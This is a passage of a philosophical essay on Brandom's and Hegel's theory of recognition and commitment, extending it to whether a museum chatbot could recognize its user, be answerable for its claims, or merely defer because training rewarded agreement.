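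Brandom calls this way of looking back recollection. It presents a series of past decisions as the gradual discovery of a norm that was there all along. Brandom says it depends on one's perspective whether the clerk's answer was already false when she gave it or became false when her colleagues ruled on it. Her colleagues, looking back, find out what "open" meant, but from her position, looking forward, nobody had yet settled how the word applied to a day like that. A theory that lets people's attitudes create norms has to say something like this if it also allows those people to get the norms wrong, though critics may think it avoids the question.

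### Who recognizes whom first?

Suppose the caller and the clerk were the first two people ever to recognize anybody. His recognition would help give her authority only if she recognized him, and hers would help give him authority only if he recognized her. It may seem that neither could begin to give the other authority.

The mistake in this version of the objection is to equate having an attitude with that attitude being effective. The caller can treat the clerk as having authority before having any himself, just as a man can hold out his hand before anybody shakes it. The caller's attitude creates a status only once the clerk returns it. Both then acquire authority together, so neither has to have it first.

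A second version concerns explanation, and the cards do not help with it. To recognize someone generally is to take her to have authority, and authority is itself a normative status. So the account explains normative statuses by attitudes that are about normative statuses. Brandom could try to describe the attitudes without normative words, but then they would not determine which norm people are following, because any finite record of beatings fits infinitely many rules. In the community that beats people for entering the hut without a leaf, for example, the beatings so far fit both the rule that visitors must always carry a leaf and the rule that they must carry one until next spring.

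This circle would be a serious problem for an attempt to reduce norms to something else, but Brandom disclaims that project. One can use normative notions to explain how statuses depend on one another and on attitudes. The person giving the explanation can't avoid these notions anyway. When she describes a beating as a punishment for breaking a rule, she is assessing it, as the people in the community do. The circle therefore seems tolerable to anyone who wants to know how commitments work without defining them in non-normative terms.

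Wretzel (2017), in *Normative Pragmatism, Interpretationism, and Discursive Recognition*, objects that Brandom's account of recognition cannot explain how speakers master the norms that guide their conversations. Brandom's work offers two responses. The first, in *The structure of desire and recognition*, derives recognition from biological desire, which has three parts. A hungry animal has a desire, responds to something by eating it, and in doing so treats it as food. The animal can be wrong, because what it eats may not satisfy its hunger. It can therefore treat something as having a certain significance, and find out that it does not, without possessing any normative concepts. Recognition has the same structure, except that its object is another creature that treats things as having significance.

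This makes it less mysterious that a creature could have a practical attitude toward another before either had any authority. But going from food to authority is a large step. An animal can tell it was wrong about food because it is still hungry, but it has no such simple way to tell that it was wrong about who may hold it to which commitments.

The second answer is that nobody now alive had to start from nothing. Brandom agrees that there is "always already" a functioning community of recognition for each individual to enter. Children become normative subjects by joining a community of people who already speak to one another, and who maintain its norms through what they say and how they assess what others say. This is a good answer for the clerk and her caller, who both joined long before the call. But it does not specify what a newcomer has to do to count as having joined, so Wretzel's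 objection still has some force there.

### Actual recognition and ideal recognition

Lewis thinks Brandom's framework presupposes ideal conditions, in which the people who keep score on one another all recognize each other. In actual conversations, they often don't. Some participants coerce or manipulate others, and stereotypes of race, class or sex affect whose word counts. Lewis argues that Brandom cannot explain the difference between legitimate norms and the norms that such relationships produce.

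Brandom treats mutual recognition as something people actually do, not merely as an ideal. Russon pointed out that, if so, the communities it creates will always leave somebody out. Brandom accepted this and called it a "crucial feature" of his account, since statuses depend on the attitudes people really adopt. He added that everyone who makes judgments is implicitly committed to recognizing every other normative subject, though nobody yet lives up to that commitment. On this view, two people can create a commitment in an otherwise unjust world, as long as they recognize each other.

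This deals with the complaint that the account is too ideal, but it makes the worry about legitimacy more pressing. The model does condemn outright domination, since a Master who does not recognize his servant cannot create genuine obligations by giving him orders. Cases where both parties recognize each other but one has little choice about it are harder. According to Lewis, Hegel regarded recognition as an ethical relation between free people, so compelled recognition does not count. Brandom deliberately set such matters aside in *Making It Explicit*, hoping to make progress on the norms of language without the distraction of moral ones. That may be a reasonable division of labor, but the four conditions do not require recognition to be free. Anyone who thinks a coerced promise does not bind will want to add that requirement or build it into the definition of recognition.

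### Whether this is Hegel's view

Several readers doubt that Hegel held the view that Brandom finds in him. Lewis cites Stephen Houlgate, who holds that social practices may create ordinary empirical norms but cannot account for Hegel's most fundamental categories, which are necessary because of the nature of thought itself. Sebastian Stein objects that, for Hegel, *Geist* (spirit, or the whole of a people's shared norms and institutions) explains why individuals succeed in recognizing one another, so their recognition cannot be the foundation of *Geist*. Brandom replies that *Geist* and recognition depend on each other, just as a language exists before any particular speaker but would not exist if nobody spoke it.

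Brandom also describes his reading as *de re*, meaning that he reports Hegel's commitments in light of what Brandom himself takes to be true, as a caller might report the clerk's claim about the public holiday. Hegel might not have put them that way. This defends the reading fairly well as a philosophical reconstruction, but poorly as an account of what Hegel had in mind in 1807. The arguments for the four conditions matter more here than who first thought of them.

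One dispute about Hegel does bear on those arguments. Russon accepts Brandom's analysis of recognition but denies that it captures what Hegel means by freedom. His example is Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who was a slave. The people around Epictetus did not treat him as their equal, but Russon thinks he had a status that did not depend on how they regarded him, and that he could know this for himself. Russon compares this to mathematics. Someone who sees that she must treat equals as equal experiences a requirement that seems to hold whether or not anyone else acknowledges it.

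If Russon is right, attitudes do not create every normative status, and the first of Hegel's two changes to Kant goes too far. Brandom could answer that a solitary reasoner has the concept of equality only because she learned a language from others, but that would not explain what makes the requirement binding. The objection is weaker against the second change. Epictetus's dignity may not have depended on anyone's recognition, but a promise to a friend is a different kind of status, and it is much more plausible that making a promise takes two people. A slaveholder who gave no weight to Epictetus's word could not release him from that promise, because the formula requires only some party who recognizes him and whom he recognizes, and the friend could be that party.

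## Do human cases show that one-sided attribution can bind?

On the recognition account, a person acquires a commitment only if they acknowledge it and recognize someone who attributes it to them. In practice, people hold one another to commitments under weaker conditions. An army may claim a man who never meant to join it, and a court may sentence a man who denies that it has any right to try him. If such people are committed, the account's four conditions are too strict, and one-sided attribution can sometimes bind.

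### The man who took the coin

The drunk man who took the Queen's shilling fails condition 4 because he acknowledged nothing about soldiering. The recruiters do attribute a commitment to him and treat him, perhaps cynically, as someone who can bind himself. We may grant condition 2 as well, since he is an ordinary adult who lets other people hold him to his word.

He has certainly acquired some status, because the army may court-martial him if he goes home. If a friend saw him slipping away at dawn, the friend could fairly warn him that the army would come after him. But it would be false to tell him he had given his word, since nobody had asked him for it. That reproach would be fair only if he had a commitment to answer for, whereas the warning depends only on what the authorities may do to him.

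A defender of the recognition account can therefore reply that the coin gave the man only a legal status. Recruiters, officers and judges recognize one another, and they can make rules about who counts as a soldier, just as they can about which horses belong to the regiment. Those rules apply to the man whether or not he recognizes anybody. Someone loyal to *Making It Explicit* might insist that his commitment is nothing more than liability to a court-martial. But then it is hard to explain why "You gave your word" is an unfair reproach to him but a natural one to a deserter who enlisted sober.

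The defender could also argue that the man acknowledged the commitment implicitly, as the museum clerk did when she told a caller the opening hours. The argument is less convincing for him, because the clerk at least meant to give an answer. It works better for a sober recruit who knows what the coin means but hasn't asked how long he will have to serve. He acknowledges that he is enlisting, even though the commitment turns out to involve more than he had in mind. The argument also works for the drunk man if an officer explains everything in the morning and offers to take the coin back, but the man decides to stay, draws his pay and learns to drill. His commitment then dates from that morning.

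### The museum's promise

Corporations seem to be bound even though they have no mind that could acknowledge anything. Suppose the museum is a company and sells an annual pass that promises, in print, to refund visitors if the galleries close for more than a month. The director who wrote the promise has retired, and the clerk has never read it. When the galleries close for the winter, a visitor asks for her refund.

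The visitor recognizes the museum and attributes a commitment to it. Conditions 2 and 4 look doubtful, because the museum has no mind and nobody who works there has promised this visitor anything. Yet the museum plainly owes her a refund. This obligation doesn't seem merely legal, because she could fairly complain, "You gave your word."

A more promising view is that the museum acknowledges its commitments through the people who act for it. The trustees approved the wording, the finance office pays claims, and the clerk can forward the visitor's letter to someone with the authority to settle the claim. The same people hold visitors to their obligations, for instance by charging them for lost audio guides. On this view, the museum meets conditions 2 and 4, although no single employee meets them on its behalf, so the case is not one-sided.

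If all the staff leave and only a registered name and a bank account remain, the visitor may still have a legal claim to some of the money. But until a liquidator arrives, nobody can admit the promise or argue about its terms, so the museum seems to have a debt and little else.

### The defendant who denies the court's authority

The defendant is a harder case because he can recognize the court but refuses to. Suppose a man borrows £500 from his neighbor and doesn't repay it. The neighbor sues, and the judge orders the man to pay by Friday. The man replies that the court has no authority over him. Conditions 2 and 4 are missing between him and the court.

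The recognition account can explain the debt itself. The man acknowledged it to his neighbor when he took the money, the two of them recognize each other, and the account requires only one party who shares mutual recognition with him. This appeal to a wider community also explains how many people who defy an institution can still be bound, since they usually have commitments to somebody else. But it doesn't explain the duty to pay by Friday, which the judge imposed. The defender might add that the man recognizes his neighbor, who recognizes the court, so on Brandom's principle about chains of recognition he ought to recognize the court too. But he doesn't, and condition 2 concerns the recognition he actually gives.

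Perhaps a defendant who denies a court's authority acknowledges it just by answering. *Slurs, Interpellation, and Ideology* (Kukla, 2018) takes up Louis Althusser's idea of "interpellation", which means hailing people in a way that assigns them a social identity, and argues that it is hard to escape. A driver who speeds off when he hears a police siren only becomes a fugitive. A student who answers the roll call like a waitress, with "Can I help you?", is still a student, though a bad one. By the same reasoning, a man who tells the judge that she has no authority over him is a defiant defendant. At his trial in 1649, Charles I refused to plead because he denied that the court was lawful, and the judges treated his refusal as a confession.

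This proves less than the defender needs. Someone who shouts "You have no right to do this" at a kidnapper has answered him and knows he was addressing her, but she hasn't granted him any authority. Resistance shows that a person understands the role others are giving her, but she can understand it without being bound by it.

The man's behavior outside this case is better evidence. If he sued a garage in the same court last year and was glad of the judgment, he accepted that the court could settle disputes when he was the one complaining. His denial now would then look more like evasion than a real lack of recognition.

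The man's relation to the court also differs from his relation to his neighbor. *Pathologies of Recognition* (Canivez 2011) distinguishes recognition between individuals from recognition between an individual and a community, and reports Ludwig Siep's finding that for Hegel the norm of reciprocity applies only between individuals. Canivez also doubts that the two-party formula fits the state, since citizens who form an organized political community are not a separate party from it. A defender could therefore look for the man's recognition of the court in his part in public life, such as voting or calling the police. This may work for a citizen, but it would not work for a foreigner whom an occupying army puts on trial. There the defender has to fall back on a merely legal status, and many people would agree that the foreigner owes that court nothing.

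### What a demand presupposes

A judge who gives an order to a defiant man is still giving him an order, even though he takes it as just a threat. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of demands helps to explain this. He calls a reason "second-personal" when it depends on one person's authority to make a claim on another. In the 3:AM interview *from the second person*, he gives the example of the interviewer's questions. The interviewer expected Darwall to treat being asked as at least some reason to answer.

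Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, argues that such reasons presuppose recognition on both sides:

1. In addressing a demand to someone, the speaker claims an entitlement to make it.
2. She presumes that the addressee recognizes this entitlement. If he didn't, he would see her as merely coercing him.
3. She also has to recognize his capacity and entitlement to see her authority as legitimate, or she would be setting out merely to coerce him.

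The two need not recognize each other as equals. A commanding officer has to recognize a soldier to some degree, but he has authority over the soldier that the soldier doesn't have over him. Stern allows that moral demands may require equality as well.

If this is right, anyone who demands an explanation presupposes that the addressee can recognize her authority. But people can presuppose things that are false. A man who shouts at a barometer may address it as if it could recognize his authority, but his shouting does not give it that ability. So we can learn from a complaint what the speaker takes the addressee to be, but we have to examine the addressee to find out whether the speaker is right.

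The argument also suggests a weaker version of condition 2. The judge can address the debtor properly if he is able to see her authority as legitimate and has good reason to, whether or not he does. On this version the debtor is committed to paying by Friday, which seems right, and his case is the best counterexample of the four to the strict version of the recognition account. But the weaker version would be hard for Brandom to accept, and would move him back toward Kant. He holds that attitudes create every normative status, and whether somebody has good reason to recognize a court doesn't seem to depend only on anyone's attitudes.

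Stern's main thesis is that recognition doesn't always involve authority. His chief evidence is a scene in Hegel's *Phenomenology* in which a wrongdoer confesses to someone who has been judging him, and expects a similar confession in return. The judge at first refuses, but his "hard heart" eventually breaks and the two forgive each other. Many readers think that each then accepts the other's authority to hold him to account, and Stern counts Brandom among those who understand recognition this way. Stern thinks that the judge and the wrongdoer both give up that authority. A judge can forgive by waiving a condemnation he was entitled to make, but on Stern's reading, Hegel's judge forgives because he sees that he is no better than the wrongdoer and was never entitled to condemn him. The two recognize each other as fellow sinners, and neither can call the other to account, though both can still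 see that they have done wrong.

The four conditions can still hold even if Stern is right about Hegel, because Brandom defines general recognition in terms of authority. But Stern's reading does show that a person can recognize someone, in an ordinary and important sense, without treating them as answerable. Stern suggests that this broader recognition is more likely found in love than in respect. It is probably most of the recognition a parent gives a newborn.

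### Calling an infant into speech

A mother says to her three-month-old daughter, who is gurgling at two toys, "The blue one? All right, but then you'll go to sleep. Is that a promise?" The baby gurgles again, and her mother says "Good". The mother is treating her daughter as a speaker and attributing a promise to her, at least half seriously, but conditions 2 and 4 are not met. In *The Practical Significance of the Second-Person Relation*, James Lewis (2019) describes second-person relations as holding between people who knowingly interact with each other, and the baby is at best beginning to do that.

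The child has no commitment, and her mother would not accuse her of breaking a promise at midnight. But if nobody ever talked to her like this, she probably would not learn to make promises. The mother's false attribution may therefore help make later ones true.

The best model of how one-sided attribution could bind comes from *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'* (2009), in which Kukla and Mark Lance discuss "interpellation and induction into normative space". They think philosophers have paid too much attention to statements of fact. Hanna (2009), in a review also titled *'Yo!' and 'Lo!'*, explains that they sort speech acts by who is in a position to perform them and whom they affect. Anyone with the evidence can state a fact, and the statement is available to everyone, whereas a promise or a reproach comes from a particular person and makes a claim on a particular person. Kukla and Lance argue that nobody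 could speak a language without being able to call to other people ("Yo!") and draw attention to things ("Lo!").

Calling "Hello, Eli!" recognizes that the person is Eli and asks him to recognize that the caller has identified him correctly. In the later paper, Kukla explains how a call can help make someone into the person it seems only to identify. When a teacher calls the roll, each child answers "Here!" as expected. The children are already enrolled on paper, but they acquire the identity of students by responding to many such calls, until reacting as a student comes naturally. Each call treats a child as already being the student she is still becoming, which Kukla calls "constitutive misrecognition".

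The mother's talk fits this pattern. At first she provides both halves of the conversation. Later her daughter turns when she hears her name, and later still the daughter answers. At every stage the mother treats her as slightly more of a speaker than she is. A defender of the recognition account can say that the mother is anticipating a status her daughter does not yet have.

In this model, the mother begins alone but needs a response to finish. Kukla thinks a call succeeds only if it has enough social authority behind it to make a claim on the addressee, and the addressee responds by recognizing herself in it. Ignoring a call counts as answering it only for someone who recognizes that the call is for her, so a cat that sleeps through a roll call hasn't answered it.

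Even a call that gets a response can't give someone just any status. Kukla quotes the writer Ross Gay, who has heard black people described as criminals all his life and has begun to suspect himself. When the police pull him over, he prays there are no drugs in the car, although he doesn't use any. Other people's attributions have changed how he sees himself and how he has to behave around the police, but they haven't made him guilty of anything. Prien (2021), in *Slurs Subordinate by Cueing the Ideology*, builds on Kukla's account but claims less for hailing, which he takes to call on people to activate a role they already have. On that view, the mother's calls could remind her daughter of a place in the conversation only if something else had already given her one.

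The attribution becomes correct only if the child meets the missing conditions herself. She has to do more than turn toward a voice, which a puppy can also do. She has to treat some calls as having a claim on her, which includes being able to refuse them or complain that they are unfair. If she says she has brushed her teeth and her father shows her the dry toothbrush, she has to see that she must take back what she said or explain. She also has to hold her parents to what they say ("You said we'd go to the park") and object when they attribute to her something she never said. She is then acknowledging commitments and granting other people the authority to attribute them, and she expects the same authority in return.

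She may manage parts of this with one familiar person before she can do it with strangers. Schmidt and colleagues, who study infants' grasp of norms, distinguish understanding how "we", you and I, ought to do something here and now from understanding social norms, which apply more generally. She also need not join on an exact date. Hanna reports that Kukla and Lance think there is only one community of speakers, with blurred edges, and that full participation in it is an ideal people rarely if ever meet. Hanna finds their case for a single community weak, but the idea of partial membership doesn't depend on it.

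Growing up doesn't make the early attributions true after the fact. When the girl is four, nobody concludes that at three months old she had promised to go to sleep. The clerk's case is different, because once her colleagues decide what "open" means, they may conclude that her answer had been false all along.

### Which one-sided attributions survive

An army can put a man on its rolls without his understanding or consent, because the people who run the army and the courts recognize one another and will act on the entry. This one-sided attribution gives him a legal status and exposes him to penalties, but it doesn't mean that he has given his word. A parent's attributions to a baby help teach her to speak, and they rely on her responding more and more fully as she grows. They don't commit her to anything until she does.

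Only the defendant plausibly acquires a commitment while refusing to recognize the party that attributes it. That attribution depends on whether he can recognize the court and has good reason to, and often on whether he has recognized it when it suited him. A user's complaint to a chatbot could bind it in the same way only if the chatbot could recognize the user's authority. If the chatbot is more like the baby, treating it as committed might still be a sensible way to begin, but it would not be committed until it recognized the user in return.

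## What would count as a language model recognizing its user?

A child becomes answerable for what she says when she starts holding other people to their words and lets them hold her to hers. To become answerable in the same way, a language model would have to recognize its user and acknowledge the commitments the user attributes to it. But "recognize" could mean anything from a pattern of replies to a moment of self-awareness, so it has to be defined more precisely before anyone can check whether a model does it.

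### Three criteria

A chatbot that gave its user what Brandom calls general recognition would meet three criteria:

1. It treats the user as able to undertake commitments.
2. It holds the user to the commitments she undertakes.
3. It grants the user the authority to hold it to its own.

Suppose a teacher tells a museum's chatbot that she is bringing twenty pupils to a workshop, then asks it to reserve thirty lunches, one for each pupil. If the chatbot treats her as able to commit herself, it takes the first figure as something she has vouched for, unlike a figure in a newsletter she had pasted into the chat. It holds her to that figure by asking which number is right before reserving anything. Now suppose she complains, "You said there'd be a free guide". If the chatbot did say so, granting her authority means providing the guide or admitting the mistake. If it said only that guides were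 available, it should tell her that.

The unfair complaint matters because it is easy to mistake obedience for recognition. The teacher's authority covers only what the chatbot actually told her. If the chatbot would apologize just as readily for an offer she had invented, it isn't acknowledging anything when it apologizes for a real one. She would also be like Hegel's Master, whom the servant can never correct.

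Like the museum clerk, the chatbot doesn't need special words to acknowledge a particular commitment. It acknowledges the commitment if its answer constrains what it does next. It should avoid contradicting that answer, and should defend or withdraw it when the teacher objects.

This leaves open what "treating" and "holding" involve. A library's lending software records that a borrower has taken out a book and blocks further loans if the book is overdue. In a sense, the software holds him to a commitment. Hardly anyone would say it recognizes him, but people will disagree about what it lacks.

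### The thin reading

On a thin reading, to recognize someone is just to respond to them in the right pattern of ways. Brinck and Balkenius (2018) give a detailed account of this kind for robots in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted robots that people could work with as partners, without making the robots look human or play on their users' feelings.

They describe recognition as a process. The robot first identifies the person, which means picking up from his movements, gaze or voice what he is likely to do. It then confirms to him that it has noticed him, perhaps with a greeting or just by moving slightly differently. After that the two take turns leading and following, until what each does depends on the other. A robot that says hello because it is scripted to has not begun this process, since its greeting serves no joint purpose. The partners are equals only in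 a "functional or practical" sense, relative to the task. For a robot that accompanies joggers, that might mean keeping pace.

Much of this depends on having a body, and a chatbot has no gaze to meet. The larger difficulty is that a robot can keep pace with a jogger without being answerable to him for anything. Brinck and Balkenius cite Brandom's definition of recognition but set such notions aside as too demanding for robots. To apply their approach to chatbots, we have to restore Brandom's demand while still requiring nothing behind the pattern of responses. A chatbot would then recognize its user if, across a wide range of conversations, it responded to her claims as commitments and to her challenges as challenges.

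*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers some support for using mental vocabulary in this modest way. It distinguishes mental states that one can understand in undemanding terms, as some philosophers understand beliefs and desires, from more demanding ones such as conscious experience. It argues that attributing undemanding states to a language model is sometimes justified and does not imply that the model has them just as humans do. A defender of the thin reading would count recognition among the undemanding states.

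The thin reading can explain what is wrong with the lending software without mentioning feelings. The software's responses are too narrow to count as holding anybody to anything. If the borrower says he returned the book yesterday, nothing happens until a librarian steps in, and the software can't distinguish a borrower who took the book from a thief who used his card. But the thin reading cannot exclude a chatbot so easily, because a chatbot can at least reply to the borrower.

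### What a thicker reading might add

Hegel's account of recognition is also an account of self-consciousness, so a reader of Hegel might require a chatbot to be self-conscious before it can recognize its user. Brandom's theory has a requirement like this, since the clerk who failed to notice that desk two was hers had acknowledged nothing. Similarly, the chatbot has to treat the offer of a free guide as its own, and so as one it must defend or withdraw. Correctly judging that some assistant in a transcript made the offer is not enough. This requirement still concerns what the chatbot does. One could also require the chatbot to have some experience of being itself, but the desk example gives no reason to.

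Another candidate is concern for the other person. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, holds that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they are talking to. He regards this as a kind of respect and thinks those who show it are owed respect in return. If recognition required such concern, the chatbot would have to care whether the teacher's pupils get their lunch. But Almotahari is describing an ideal form of communication, and people can be committed without living up to it. A bored clerk who doesn't care whether callers waste their morning is still answerable for the opening hours she gives them and can still tell a fair complaint from an unfair one.

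The most demanding further condition is that the model be alive. Heylighen (2026) points out in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* that an organism has to keep rebuilding and repairing itself or it dies. Some states are therefore good for it and others bad, and he traces feelings to this difference. He concludes that today's AI systems are not sentient because they do not maintain themselves.

Heylighen's argument is about sentience, but it is relevant to recognition because Brandom derives recognition from biological desire. Hunger gives an animal its own standard for what counts as a mistake, whereas a language model's standards seem to come from its developers, who decide which outputs to reward.

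It is unclear how much this proves. Even if recognition began with hunger, recognizing somebody may not always require a bodily need. The clerk's standard for opening hours is the museum schedule her employer gave her, and she makes it her own by checking what she says against it.

Another risk is treating human traits as requirements. Leighton remarks in *Do LLMs Speak?* that theories built around human speakers often seem a poor fit for artificial systems. Anyone who adds a feature to the thin reading should explain how it helps to bind people, not just observe that people have it.

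### Brandom's practical attitudes

Brandom's examples suggest that recognition requires considerable skill but little feeling. The normative attitudes of the community with the hut consist in what its members do. The parrot that squawks "red" is presumably alive and able to feel, and Brandom disqualifies it only because it lacks understanding. Brandom (2018) likewise contrasts sapience, which depends on reasoning, with the "mere sentience" that people share with many animals. *Making It Explicit* leaves open whether computers could count as "us".

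Brandom does, however, reject regularism, a version of the thin reading that would be too easy to satisfy. On this view, following a rule is just behaving in a way that regularly fits it. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, applies Brandom's criticism to chatbots. He grants that they offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but argues that in doing so they conform only to statistical norms about which words occur together. He concludes that they simulate the practice of making claims but have no position within it, because they lack the normative statuses it requires.

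This argument does not establish that the chatbot fails to recognize its user. Brandom distinguishes the clerk from a mere regularity by how she and other people assess answers, not by anything further inside her. A description of how the chatbot selects words does not settle whether it assesses answers too, just as a description of the clerk's neurons would not settle whether she does. Nor can the chatbot's lack of status be a reason to deny that it recognizes anyone. On the recognition account, parties get their statuses through recognition, so one must first find out whether the chatbot recognizes its user.

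Sambrotta is right, though, that fluent replies are not enough, and Schlangen (2022) is more precise about what to look for. In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, he distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation. A captioning system that reliably labels pictures of tigers "tiger" conforms to a norm. A participant can also appeal to the norm when challenged, for instance by pointing out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and can question it by asking "Says who?"

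Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would be indistinguishable from a participant. He replies that this assumes the data contain a single correct set of norms, which they often do not. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruits or vegetables for tax purposes. It chose vegetables, although tomatoes are botanically fruits.

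Schlangen wrote before the release of ChatGPT and thought that the language systems of the time could only conform to norms, not participate in them. His distinction is more useful now as a test. If the café is serving lunch while the galleries are shut, a chatbot that participates in the norms for "open" should be able to argue about whether its answer was true. It should also be able to concede the argument and use the word differently for the rest of the conversation.

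### The argument from stakes

Some philosophers think no amount of skill would be enough, because a chatbot has nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that assertion is a social practice governed by norms, so an asserter must be open to sanctions from the agents it interacts with. They allow that models fine-tuned for correctness may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, but hold that these models don't meet the sanctions requirement.

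Schlangen takes a similar position in a later talk, *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025). He writes of the commitment made by an assertion, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." He thinks people can be sanctioned because each is an individual with reasons to care for itself. A chatbot depends on others to maintain it, and they can restore it from a backup.

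In its most forceful form, the argument runs:

1. A party is committed only if others can sanction it for breaking the commitment.
2. A response is a sanction only if it is bad for the party that receives it.
3. Nothing is bad for a language model.
4. Therefore, a language model has no commitments.

Heylighen's account of life supports the third premise. An essay in Communications of the ACM adds that promises give people a stake in the future and that breaking them can damage a relationship. It argues that language models cannot yet take part in promising, partly because such damage does not affect them emotionally.

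If the argument is sound, it also casts doubt on whether the chatbot can meet the third criterion for recognition. The chatbot might grant the teacher the authority to hold it to its offers, but that authority would have no force because penalties wouldn't matter to the chatbot.

The second premise is the questionable one, because a sanction can consist entirely of losing an entitlement. Exclusion from the festival is such a sanction, even if the offender dislikes festivals. Schlangen himself includes loss of status among the possible consequences of a false assertion. Suppose a clerk gives a careless answer the day before she retires, and her colleagues stop passing on what she says about opening hours. Even if she doesn't mind, she was answerable for what she said and has lost the standing to have others take her word for it.

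A defender of the premise can reply that the clerk, unlike a barometer, could have minded losing her colleagues' trust. When a barometer proves unreliable, people stop consulting it, and nobody would call this a punishment. But the clerk can also change what she does in response to the loss, even if it doesn't upset her. Once she learns that her colleagues no longer take her word, she can read the hours from the schedule or pass the telephone to somebody else.

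A chatbot could in principle differ from the barometer in the same way. After the teacher catches it in a mistake about the guide, it could stop relying on the discredited claim and support its next one with a document instead of just asserting it. It would have to keep track of its own entitlements to do this, but it would not have to suffer. So whether losing an entitlement counts as a sanction depends on whether the party that loses it keeps track of its entitlements. The fact that chatbots feel no pain is not enough to rule out commitment, though this reply doesn't show that any chatbot is committed.

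The loss also has to last long enough to matter. If the teacher opens a new chat and the product has stored nothing, the chatbot starts with its credit restored. Schlangen considers that users might abandon a model that gives bad answers, or that its developer might retrain it, but he finds only "some semblance of accountability" in this, and only in aggregate. Retraining as the only real penalty would not satisfy Butlin and Viebahn's requirement either, because the teacher cannot retrain the model.

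Stakes may matter more for trust than for commitment. According to Schlangen, a hearer isn't entitled to believe a chatbot's claim, because making the claim has no enforceable effect on the chatbot. A clerk who could lose her job has a motive to check the schedule, which gives her callers some reason to trust her answer. But they would still hold her to that answer on her last afternoon at work, when she no longer had a job to lose.

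### Sapience without sentience

If a system could keep score without being able to suffer, then sapience and sentience, which always go together in people, could exist separately. In Brandom's terms, as Sambrotta explains them, sentience is the conscious awareness of embodied creatures that navigate their surroundings according to their needs. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but is not sentient. Sapience is the ability to grasp concepts and use them in reasoning. It is widely thought to presuppose sentience, but Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models, as an example of the recent suggestion that it may not.

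An inferentialist could argue for separating the two in this way:

1. To grasp a concept is to master its role in reasoning.
2. Mastering that role means being able to tell what follows from a claim, what supports it and what it rules out.
3. None of these abilities consists in feeling anything.
4. Therefore, a system could grasp concepts without feeling anything.

The second step is open to challenge, because people also learn to say "red" when they see something red and to stop when they read "stop". In an earlier paper, *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist*, Simonelli (2023) calls a theory of meaning "hyper-inferentialist" if it uses only rules that relate sentences to other sentences. A "strong" inferentialist theory adds rules that relate sentences to perception and intentional action, and he notes that most readers take Brandom's theory to be of this kind.

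A model that handled only text could meet every requirement for meaning on a hyper-inferentialist theory, but on Brandom's theory it would also need some counterpart of seeing and acting. A chatbot that can examine a photograph of the museum's door and book a ticket has something like this. Whether that amounts to perception and action is a further dispute, but anyone who denies it on the grounds that the chatbot lacks feelings would also need to argue that perception and action require them.

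For Brandom, a system could not really reason well about opening hours while treating nobody as an authority, because understanding what the teacher said about her pupils includes knowing what it commits her to. A model that was sapient in his sense would therefore already go a long way toward meeting the first two criteria. Sambrotta agrees that sentience is not all that matters here. He thinks the crucial question is whether anything could take part in reasoning without being accountable, and he takes his analysis of language models to show that nothing could. A defender of sapience without sentience can accept this and reply that losing entitlement is a sufficient form of accountability.

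### When training produces the deference

If the museum's chatbot accepts the teacher's complaint only because its developers rewarded replies that people prefer, its acceptance may seem worth no more than the servant's deference to the Master.

The Master's trouble comes partly from his refusal to recognize the servant, a mistake that a user who believes the chatbot can commit itself does not make. But the servant also defers because he has been beaten, and training arguably leaves the chatbot no more choice than he had. Anyone who adds a fifth condition, that recognition must be free, will have to decide whether training is a form of coercion.

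Coercion normally makes a person act against an opinion he already has. The servant may well believe that the Master has no right to his obedience, and he may stop obeying once the threat is gone. Training instead forms the model's dispositions and need not override any earlier ones. A better comparison might be a drug that makes people accept the authority of whoever gives it to them. The drug threatens nobody, but their acceptance would be worthless because they would accept an unfair demand as readily as a fair one. If the drug instead made people better at telling fair demands from unfair ones, their acceptance of a fair demand would be worth having, even though the ability came from a drug.

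Recognition on the thin reading therefore depends on which dispositions the training produces. A chatbot that learned to agree with everyone is like the servant at his most frightened. One that learned to concede when the user is right and hold its ground when she is wrong would recognize her on this reading, even though it had no choice in the matter. Training on people's preferences could produce either result, since people sometimes reward correction and sometimes flattery.

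The museum's control over the chatbot is a separate problem. The museum might instruct the chatbot never to admit mistakes, and if the chatbot obeys, the teacher can no longer hold it to anything. An employer could give the clerk the same order, but she might follow it while still believing that the caller is right, and perhaps find a way to let him know. If the chatbot has no comparable independence, any authority the teacher had came from the museum, which could also take it away. It would then be more accurate to say that the museum had recognized her through the chatbot.

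Children don't choose their upbringing either, and adults correct them constantly. Schlangen cites a 1986 study by Golinkoff in which about half of the attempts to communicate by children aged twelve to eighteen months led to some kind of repair. Sambrotta thinks the resemblance to a model's training is superficial, because people who correct a child take her to have undertaken a commitment and to be answerable for it, while training merely calibrates a system to reproduce statistical patterns.

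This contrast is fair for the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text and nobody is talking to it. In later stages people judge its answers, but someone who marks an answer down is not usually complaining to the model, and the model has no chance to object before its weights change. A child can object to a correction. If her father tells her that the animal next door is a dog and not a tiger, she may reply that Tiger is its name, and he will have to withdraw the correction.

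Sambrotta holds that practices of correction constitute the norms of language. That may be true, but it doesn't imply that every speaker must have learned the norms by being corrected. If a woman woke from an operation able to speak Finnish, people in Helsinki would hold her to what she said in it. This suggests that how someone got an ability matters less once she has it. It doesn't prove that upbringing is dispensable, because she would already have learned what a promise is in the usual way.

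Upbringing still matters as evidence. By the time a child says "Sorry, I was wrong", her parents have usually seen her refuse to say it when she thought she was right. The same words from a chatbot are weaker evidence, because its developers may have rewarded it for apologizing whether or not it was wrong. To interpret its apology, one would need to know when it refuses to apologize.

### Proto-assertion and partial recognition

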